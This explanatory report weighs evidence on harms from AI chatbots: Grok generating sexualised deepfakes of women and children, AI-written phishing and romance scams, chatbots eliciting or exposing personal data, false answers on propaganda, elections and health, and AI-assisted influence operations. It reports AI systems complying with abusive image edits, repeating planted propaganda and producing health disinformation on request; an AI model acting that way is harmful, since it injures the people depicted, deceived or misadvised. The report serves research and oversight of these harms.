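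Even by the lowest of these figures, Grok repeatedly made such images of children and posted them in public. Regulators don't need an exact total to conclude that the safeguards failed. An exact total would matter more for working out how many children need help, but it would have to count children rather than images.

### How many people were harmed?

A person can appear in one edited image or in hundreds. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research finding that Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for faked sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. That is about 11 videos per person. The ratio for Grok could be very different, because its users could take any photo they came across and edit it in a few seconds.

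Most of the people affected probably weren't famous. Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's collection showed a public figure whom the AI model recognised, and Conger and colleagues found that the women pictured included everyday users of X as well as influencers, musicians and actresses. Bouchaud counted about 8,500 users who had requested the 20,000 images.

Company records don't help much in measuring these harms. When the Privacy Commissioner asked for a breakdown of the harmful deepfakes that Grok had made, X replied that, as of 6 March 2026, it had removed 126 posts reported by users in Canada, which it had classed as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. The count excludes unreported posts, and X didn't say how many of the 126 came from Grok. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a similar breakdown for its app and website.

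Most evidence about the effects on victims comes from individual accounts. One woman posted on 5 January that she hadn't given permission for a sexualised image of herself and wanted it deleted immediately. The Privacy Commissioner lists damage to reputation, lost jobs and sexual extortion as risks, but didn't measure how often they occurred. A survey of people whose photos Grok edited could measure this, as well as how long the images stayed online.

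### What regulators have found

Canada's Privacy Commissioner ruled in June 2026 that X and xAI had both broken privacy law, because they had no valid consent to use people's photos in this way and a reasonable person wouldn't consider the practice appropriate. The ruling treats even a faked image as personal information about the person it shows.

The companies argued that the user who writes the prompt is responsible for the image. The Commissioner disagreed, because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and made it available as part of a business. In its risk assessment, xAI had rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk and hadn't considered that large numbers of users might do it at once.

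X said its changes had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but did not give the earlier number. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada therefore treated the complaint as unresolved. The companies refused to suspend the image tool but agreed to independent audits. The Commissioner's office has no power to order companies to comply (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

Other regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) had reached no finding by 14 October, nine months after the British regulator opened the case, though Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom did find that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, which wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. X then fixed the problem. Two data protection regulators, the UK's ICO (2026) and Ireland's Data Protection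 Commission (2026), opened their own inquiries in February.

The European Commission's case was also undecided in early December, according to Vergnolle. She found that X's three annual risk reports under EU law never mentioned Grok. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told they hadn't consented. This was a test, so it doesn't show how often real users got such images.

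### Counts of victims from other sources

A few sources count people or complaints, but they cover faked sexual images in general and rarely show which tool someone used. In *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), the child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. The survey predates Grok's image editing, so it suggests deepfake nudes were already fairly common among young people before a major chatbot made them easier to create.

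British children can report sexual images of themselves to a confidential helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives the number of these reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake.

| | All of 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with suspected faked images | 397 | 420 |
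| Of these, reports where analysts confirmed that the images were illegal | 221 | 268 |

The monthly rate more than doubled. Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness, since the form has let children say that an image was fake only since 2025. The figures also include images edited without AI. Many children never tell anyone, so the true number of victims is probably much higher than the number of reports.

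Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the foundation's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images. The analysts found some images on chatbot services, which also offered simulated abuse scenarios, but most such material can come from image generators that aren't chatbots. AI-generated material was still a fairly small part of all the abuse material the analysts handled.

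Large totals can be misleading, as US figures show. NCMEC, the US centre that receives reports of child sexual exploitation, counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. However, NCMEC's *The work never stops* says that 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. According to Stanford CIS, Amazon's reports in the first half of that year were of 380,000 matches with known abuse images in data it had collected for training AI. Amazon said that none of them were AI-generated.

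Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, still around six times the total for 2024. Only some of those concern people making images. More than 7,000 were about users who had generated or possessed AI abuse material, and more than 30,000 were about attempts to generate it. Even these smaller figures are not counts of victims, because a report can concern several children or no identifiable child.

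In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the parliament. But they used "linked" loosely. They found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women. Another category covered 22 members whose portrait or biography appeared beside a link to a nudify tool. Such a page invites people to abuse the politician and may well be distressing, but it doesn't show that anyone made an image.

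### Bullying and stalking

Evidence on other forms of harassment is much thinner, and Amidu's list has no study of one person using a chatbot to harass another.

The Grok case partly fills this gap, because some of the abuse looked like ordinary cyberbullying. Bouchaud found teenagers, mostly girls, who had posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as showing them as a ballerina. Other users then added their own requests. Under one post, they asked for a series of degrading edits, some sexual and some not, and Grok complied each time. A classmate with photo-editing software could have made similar pictures years ago, but it would have taken some skill, and the pictures wouldn't have appeared automatically under the girl's own post.

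The man in the Massachusetts cyberstalking case allegedly used chatbots differently, to talk to strangers. A chatbot could make this kind of stalking worse by keeping up conversations that would take a person hours every day. Court records may be the best place to look for more examples, although prosecutors have little reason to mention a chatbot unless it matters to the charge. Harassment in text also leaves fewer traces of AI than an edited photo does, because the victim can't see that the bully got the messages from a chatbot.

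### Do AI-written scams work?

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link, hand over a password or send money. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 participants and recorded who clicked the link (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024).

| Type of email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
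| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Personalised by human experts | 54% |
| Personalised entirely by AI | 54% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, each of the higher figures could easily be off by 20 percentage points. The experiment can't show that AI and experts are equally good, but it is fairly strong evidence that both are much better than a generic email.

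The result matters mainly because of cost. Few criminals would pay an expert to research and write to thousands of people one by one, so most people have received generic emails. If AI makes personal emails almost free, a gang that writes to 1,000 people might get around 540 clicks instead of 120. Not every click would lead to a loss, because some people would close the page and a bank or browser would stop others. Spam filters would also block some of the emails.

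Romance scams take longer because the swindler has to build trust before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) compared an AI agent with human operators in week-long conversations. Participants trusted the AI more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. The team also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam operations and concluded that these organisations already use language models widely.

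The interviews are important because they connect the experiment to real crime, but they don't show how much AI adds to victims' losses. Scam compounds already take large sums using human workers, many of them trafficked, so AI may partly replace that labour rather than reach new victims. Agreeing to a small request in a study is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

### Can official figures show how much fraud involves AI?

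The scale of fraud carried out through chatbots is known only very roughly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024, but it sorts them by type of scheme, such as investment fraud, so a scam written by a language model falls into the same category as one written by a person.

Asking victims whether the scammer used AI solves only part of the problem, because they can report only what they noticed. They may recognize a faked video, but they usually can't tell that AI produced a well-written text message. Some will also suspect AI when a person wrote the whole message. Police could get better figures from the computers and chatbot accounts of the scammers they arrest, though those scammers may not be typical.

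Figures from social media have a similar limitation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, which appeared on users' screens billions of times in the EU. Some used AI-made or altered content to impersonate public figures and promote fake investments. The totals cover all scam adverts, with or without AI, and people who scroll past an advert lose no money to it. A faked video in an advert is evidence about chatbots only if a chatbot made it or talks to the people who click.

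None of the fraud studies on Amidu's list appears to measure victims' losses either. To estimate those losses, researchers would need cases where they know both which tools the scammer used and how much the victim paid.

### What chatbots do with personal information

Concern about chatbots and privacy predates ChatGPT. *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services* (Edu, Mulligan and colleagues, 2022) examined bots that people add to group chats on Discord. In a leading directory, 55% of the bots asked for "administrator" permission, which gives very broad access to a group. Of the bots that asked for permissions, only 4.35% provided a privacy policy. Most of these bots' developers could therefore have collected messages without explaining what they did with them, but the figures don't show how many did.

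Many of those bots ran simple commands and collected whatever others had written, but a language model can also be used to question people. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues randomly assigned 502 people to chat with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to draw out personal details. The malicious versions obtained significantly more information. A friendly, sympathetic approach was the most effective, and people who encountered it saw relatively little risk to their privacy.

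This is better evidence than most research on fraud provides, because participants actually disclosed more, and random assignment means that the chatbot's behaviour was the cause. People might disclose even more to a companion chatbot they talk to every night. But study participants may assume that the researchers will protect their answers, which could make them more open than they would be with an unknown app.

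Chatbots can also expose personal information when they aren't designed to deceive users. Conversations in Grok's app are private unless the user shares a link, according to the Privacy Commissioner. But in August 2025 Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations that users had shared this way, some containing personal details. A few weeks earlier, Fast Company had found nearly 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's results. OpenAI had let users tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and it soon withdrew the option.

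In both cases people had chosen to share something, though many probably thought they were sending a link to a friend. The totals count conversations rather than people, and most of the conversations may identify nobody. Unlike a chat about a recipe, which is harmless in public, one that includes a full name and a diagnosis could lead to someone losing a job. Researchers could read a random sample of the exposed chats to find out how many identify a person, but they would be doing so without the writers' permission. To measure harm, they would also have to ask the writers whether anyone had found the conversations and used them against them.

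## How often do chatbots give people false information?

Published figures range from a few per cent of answers to 90%, mainly because testers ask different questions and count different faults. When journalists tested six popular chatbots on foreign propaganda in July 2026, the chatbots correctly rejected it about three-quarters of the time and did better than search engines. Doctors who graded health advice from 2024 models judged between 5% and 13% of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. No study covered here measures how often chatbots give false information in ordinary use.

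### How an accuracy test works

Testers can sample the questions people usually ask chatbots, or ask about subjects on which false claims are spreading. The second approach finds more errors, but the resulting error rate applies only to those subjects.

Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. A neutral question asks whether something happened, while a leading question assumes that it did. Leading questions can be sincere, since someone who has seen a false post may well believe it. A third kind of prompt imitates a propagandist, for example by asking for an article that presents a false claim as true. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, uses all three. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harder prompts as a test of chatbots where the stakes are highest. That is reasonable for testing safeguards, but a chatbot that writes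 propaganda on request hasn't misled the person who requested it.

ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). It asked each model 15 ordinary voter questions and five adversarial ones for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. Because the prompts are labelled by type, an analyst can calculate a separate error rate for the ordinary questions.

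Testers also decide whether the chatbot can search the web. Without search, it relies on training data that doesn't cover events from the week of the test. Searching lets it find a fact check published an hour earlier, but can also turn up propaganda.

Finally, the measured rate of false information depends on how strictly graders judge the answers. They may count only false statements, or they may also count a missing warning, a partisan source or a correction that comes too late in the answer.

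### Chatbots and search engines on foreign propaganda

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test based on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard wrote one neutral and one leading question about each story and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which had web access. All six chatbots rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

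About three-quarters of answers counted as debunks, meaning that they challenged the false claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Some of the others were muddled rather than simply wrong. When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, then said in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

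NPR compared chatbots with search engines by how often each failed to challenge the false story at all. Chatbots failed less often, even though the standard favored search engines. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link near the bottom was enough to pass, even if most people click a bad one at the top.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's mostly failed to, though they appeared for fewer than half of the queries. The summaries may matter more than the chatbots because more people see them. According to ISD, about 10% of Americans say they get news from chatbots, while 60% say they read AI summaries of search results.

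Summaries also contain claims that their sources don't support, though some of these claims are true. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis that found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries lacked support. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study for The New York Times that found unsupported claims in 37% to 56% of answers. The results may be closer than they look, because one answer can contain several claims. If a summary contains five claims, and each has an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, about 45% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − (8/9)⁵).

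Google objected that the NPR questions were rare and didn't represent normal use. That is a fair reason not to apply the three-quarters figure to everyday questions. Each chatbot also answered only 30 questions, so its score could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

### Why other news tests look worse

In August 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported that it had recorded 39 major errors in five months of testing three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Since February, its reporters had been asking the chatbots neutral questions about claims they were fact-checking, just before publishing their own articles. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one of the Gemini models all identified a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real.

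Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Its list covers 33 claims that at least one model got wrong before the fact check came out. That would be about a third of the claims if the reporters asked about 100 in total, or about one in 15 if they asked about 500.

Full Fact's questions were probably harder than NPR's, even though they were neutral. Its reporters asked them before publishing their own fact check, whereas some of NPR's false stories were months old, so other people had had time to debunk them. After publication, Full Fact recorded only six errors, five of them repeats. Most of the claims (27 of 33) also concerned pictures or videos. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the files, so the chatbots may not have seen the images.

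OpenAI and Google also complained that Full Fact had used a channel meant for developers instead of the ordinary apps. Google said that when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, the chatbot consistently debunked them. However, Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so the result doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read when Full Fact ran its test.

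The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest test by public broadcasters, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which used a broader definition of failure. Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Poor sourcing was more common than inaccuracy.

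NewsGuard's repeated audits can show changes over time, but they need careful reading. In August 2025, chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers, about double the rate of a year earlier. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reproduces the 35% figure. The rate likely rose because developers had made chatbots decline fewer prompts and had given them access to the web, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

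The drop in refusals explains much of the rise in false answers. By NewsGuard's count, chatbots declined to answer 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of prompts that got a false answer rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that got a correct debunking rose from 51% to 65%. Among prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose less sharply, from 26% to 35%.

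The mix of prompts can change a result just as much. Suppose, hypothetically, that a chatbot gives a bad answer to 10% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of those that imitate a propagandist. Its overall rate of bad answers could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on the mix.

| Mix of prompts | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|
| All neutral | 10% |
| Nine neutral for every leading one | 12% |
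| Half neutral, half leading, as in the NPR test | 20% |
| A third of each kind, as in NewsGuard's audits | 33% |

If most people ask neutral questions, the second row is the best guide to what they see. But someone who has just read several false posts may mostly ask leading questions, and their rate of false answers would be closer to 30%.

The scoring method makes an even bigger difference in Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots. It rates 90% of answers about the US midterm elections as flawed, counting factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), only about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half were flawed only in their slant or sources. Citing state media can be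 a serious fault, but it can also be the right way to report what a government said.

Even 36% is well above the broadcasters' figure of 20% for major inaccuracies. Part of the gap may be because Forum AI's figure includes answers with any factual error, even a long answer that gets nine facts right and one minor date wrong.

### How planted propaganda reaches chatbots

Propagandists can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing many articles on a subject that few reliable sources cover. Researchers call such a subject a data void. When a user asks about it, the chatbot searches the web and finds mostly the planted articles. If it doesn't check who wrote them, it repeats their claims and lists them as sources, which makes the answer look well researched.

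When NewsGuard tested ten leading models on invented corruption stories about Ukraine's leaders, several repeated the stories as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the Russian campaign behind these stories, which involve luxury properties such as the "Vuni Palace hotel and casino" in Cyprus. Few reliable outlets have reason to mention the Ukrainian government and that hotel in the same article, so a search for both probably finds the hoax first.

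Some planted sites look like local newspapers. In a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard found that a chatbot described ChicagoChron.com, part of a Russian network, as having "a reputation for accuracy." Current chatbots are sometimes more cautious. When asked in the NPR test how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. But in NewsGuard's 2026 audit, DeepSeek answered a similar question in Mandarin with a Russian state media claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited a fake news site for the same story.

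How often chatbots repeat false claims seems to depend on the language. Chatbots in that audit repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. The rate also depends on the developer. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) describes another NewsGuard test, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk such claims 53% of the time. That test used only ten false claims, all favourable to China, so it provides little evidence of how accurate those chatbots are on other subjects.

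Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher interviewed by NPR, has found that AI tools make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. This suggests that false claims are most dangerous in their first days, when chatbots have few other sources to draw on.

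### Election sources and voting rules

Domestic groups use similar methods. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes results that two NewsGuard analysts published in Politico in September 2026. The analysts tested seven AI tools on subjects recently covered by 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local news. The tools cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 answers, and the rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer mentioned that the site was partisan.

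The analysts didn't grade whether the answers were true, so the 48.2% is not a rate of false answers. It also doesn't apply to election questions in general, because the analysts took their subjects from the partisan sites' own coverage, and those sites were bound to be unusually relevant. The missing labels are the more worrying result, because a voter who mistakes a site run by a campaign's allies for a local newspaper has no reason to discount its claims.

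Mistakes about voting rules are easier to identify, since a deadline is either right or wrong. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. That figure is the top of the range, not an average. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* describes chatbots avoiding some of the obvious errors of earlier models, but still giving voters less complete information than state and local sources do.

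Completeness matters here because rules differ between states and sometimes between counties. A chatbot can describe the general rule correctly but still leave out the local exception that applies to the user.

### Health advice

Omissions are an even bigger problem in medicine. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025; published in npj Digital Medicine in February 2026), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 questions to four chatbots and had doctors grade the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The questions came from search-engine suggestions, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The team collected nearly all the answers between September and December 2024, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.0 or 3.1.

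Doctors judged between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of answers to be problematic, meaning worse than a specialist's written reply. They judged between 5.0% (Claude) and 13.5% (GPT-4o) to be unsafe, meaning that following the advice could cause harm.

Many of the problematic answers contained nothing false. The most common fault was failing to ask for details that would change the advice. For example, when asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water or diluted fruit juice for a baby. That advice would have been fine for an older child, but water can be dangerous for infants under six months.

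Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe answers a month in the US, where 43 million patients ask chatbots medical questions at least monthly. That calculation assumes the test questions were typical. Duke School of Medicine describes an analysis of 11,000 real health conversations that found patients' questions look nothing like the exam-style questions in most tests. The search suggestions are closer to real questions, but a patient can also add details or ask a follow-up. Only one doctor graded each question, and another might have been stricter. The developers have since replaced all of these models.

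Other health tests give higher rates, partly because of their subjects. In February 2025, an audit in BMJ Open asked five chatbots 50 questions each on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Half of the answers were inaccurate or incomplete, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026) reports that 19.6% of the answers were "highly problematic" and that the questions included subjects known to attract misinformation.

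Rankings also change from test to test. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, graders had safety concerns about 62.5% of Gemini's answers and 15% of ChatGPT's. Draelos and colleagues had rated Gemini slightly better than ChatGPT. The two studies used different chatbot versions and questions, so neither result is a good guide to which chatbot a patient should choose today.

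The most detailed test, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), uses doctors' questions instead of patients'. It includes ten variants of each of 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. In one case, a woman with cancer had reacted severely to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with precautions.

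Three doctors rated a long list of possible actions for each case. A system made a severe error if it recommended or omitted an action and all three doctors agreed that this could cause severe harm. In the 2026 version of the test, severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions made up more than 80% of these errors. Tools built for doctors, which search medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates.

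Wu and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers, which could be a weakness. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites research in which AI judges asked for absolute scores agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). But their grader only had to match each answer to the doctors' list, and it agreed with doctors (0.80) about as well as doctors agreed with one another (0.78). It tended to count an action as missing when the answer merely implied it, so the error rates may be somewhat too high.

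### Do wrong answers lead to wrong decisions?

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with the error rate of whatever people would otherwise have relied on. In the cases that Wu and colleagues used, doing nothing could have caused severe harm 37% of the time, more often than following the advice of any of the AI systems. In a randomised study, 101 doctors wrote better treatment plans when they had access to GPT-5.4 than when they used conventional resources. Their plans would have been better still if they hadn't left out many of its good suggestions. The study used test cases and didn't follow any patients.

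Members of the public seem to benefit less. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they normally would. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and didn't always pick the right suggestion from the chatbot's reply.

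This experiment did record users making wrong decisions, though about imaginary illnesses. It also shows why grading a chatbot's answers isn't enough, since a chatbot can pass a medical test and still leave its users no better informed. The available evidence on politics is more reassuring. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine.

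None of the accuracy tests covered here tracks whether real users were injured or lost their vote as a result of false information. The evidence of injury comes from individual cases, such as the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Draelos and colleagues mention news reports of others, including an elderly man who delayed treatment for a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke", after ChatGPT reassured him. They also mention a man with severe muscle breakdown who credited ChatGPT with saving his life by sending him to hospital. Harmful cases may be less likely to be discovered than helpful ones, because few people would think to check a patient's chat history after a death.

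## Does disinformation written by chatbots reach people and change what they believe?

Disinformation written by chatbots sometimes reaches people, but nobody has measured how many people change their beliefs because of it outside an experiment. This disinformation is deliberate, unlike most of the errors in the previous section.

There is good evidence that language models can write convincing falsehoods and that propagandists use these models. Experiments also show that a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory about as easily as it can talk them out of one. The evidence is weakest on how many people the disinformation reaches, because reports on real campaigns give the number of articles and accounts more often than the number of readers.

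### Can chatbots write convincing falsehoods?

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an early test that Spitale and colleagues ran in 2023 with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In the test, 697 people in five countries read true and false tweets, some by GPT-3 and some by real Twitter users, and couldn't tell which ones GPT-3 had written. They were slightly worse at recognising false tweets by GPT-3 than false tweets by people (a score of 0.89, against 0.92). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but participants caught most of the false tweets either way.

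GPT-3 could also write longer propaganda. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, asked people whether they agreed with the main claim of a propaganda article. Among those who had read nothing, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original article and 43.5% of those who read one that GPT-3 wrote. The GPT-3 articles therefore raised agreement about five-sixths as much as the originals did.

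Current models write much better than GPT-3, so ability is no longer much of an obstacle to producing disinformation. It is harder to predict whether a chatbot will comply with a request for it. In 2023, Menz and colleagues asked several chatbots for health disinformation. Claude 2 always refused, while ChatGPT, Google's models and Llama 2 produced it, according to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. Microsoft's Copilot refused at first but complied 12 weeks later.

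The most recent repeat of that test found equally large differences between chatbots. For *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent six chatbots 90 prompts in November 2025 about false health claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation, while Grok, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI produced it for 60% to 73% of the prompts. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* also found that safeguards against medical disinformation varied, and that none of the tested models consistently resisted producing it.

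These percentages don't directly measure the amount of disinformation. A propagandist needs only one model that complies, so strict safeguards on some chatbots may mostly send propagandists to others.

### Who uses them, and for what?

One of the first known cases, a network of AI-run Twitter accounts called fox8, was mainly commercial. Yang and Menczer (2023) studied it in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*. Its most-used hashtags were mostly about cryptocurrency, as were most of the outside accounts it engaged with. The bots also routinely interacted with one another, so replies and retweets under their posts are poor evidence of a human audience.

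The best field study of political use concerns DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. The researchers could date the change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes with the articles. According to one note, the text favoured Republicans and Trump, in line with the instructions.

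After the switch, the site's daily output was 2.4 times what it had been in its busier months before. The articles also covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns, crime and foreign news. Other changes at the site, such as extra staff, could have contributed.

Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults to find out whether quality suffered, using ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch to AI and ten from after it. Both sets clearly increased agreement with the articles' claims, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Readers also found the website equally credible. AI apparently let the operators produce more propaganda of about the same quality.

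Several campaigns from 2026 are known because OpenAI banned the accounts behind them. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts, probably from China. One generated comments and images blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. People can reasonably argue about that claim, so the deception lay partly in hiding who was making it. OpenAI also has a stake in the argument because it needs data centres. In August, Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026) described a Russian campaign that combined AI-written posts with a fake "sovereignty" index.

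OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers two more elaborate campaigns. One was a Russian operation in Latin America that aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It ran a fake research organisation whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The employees seem to have written much of what the organisation published. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

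The Russian and Iranian operatives whose accounts OpenAI banned used ChatGPT mainly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mostly wrote internal reports, and OpenAI usually didn't see them creating campaign material. Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) likewise describes operatives using the chatbot to update their bosses. The number of propagandists with ChatGPT accounts would therefore be a poor measure of how much propaganda the chatbot wrote.

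The other campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists and offered real publications articles about the US-Iran conflict. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write to editors, and generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

### How many people do these campaigns reach?

The Iranian campaign did much better with articles than with comments. Antoniuk reports that the comments attracted relatively few likes, views or replies. But OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the false names, in about a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. Most followers of a page don't see any given article, but if 1% of them did, it would have reached about 20,000 people through Facebook.

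Some of the Russian operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. These are better evidence of reach than the operators' reports to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI rated the operation "Category 5", the first it had disrupted at that level. AI may have contributed little to the operation's reach, though, because its employees did much of the work.

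Several of DC Weekly's invented stories spread widely. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues distinguish these carefully crafted stories from the rewritten news around them, which they think served mainly to make the site look genuine. The success of the invented stories therefore doesn't show that people read mass-produced AI articles. Those articles could have helped by making the site look busy and professional, but in the survey they made it no more credible than the copied articles had.

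Company reports also give an incomplete picture of AI-written disinformation. OpenAI can find only campaigns that use its own models, so a group running a downloaded model on its own computers wouldn't appear in its reports. Careful operators are harder to catch, so the known campaigns may be clumsier than average. But a campaign that went viral would attract investigators, so the largest successes are probably overrepresented among known cases.

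### What happens when people do see it?

Experiments avoid the problem of reach by showing the falsehood to every participant. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only a verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

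| Effect on the rating (scale of 1 to 5) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
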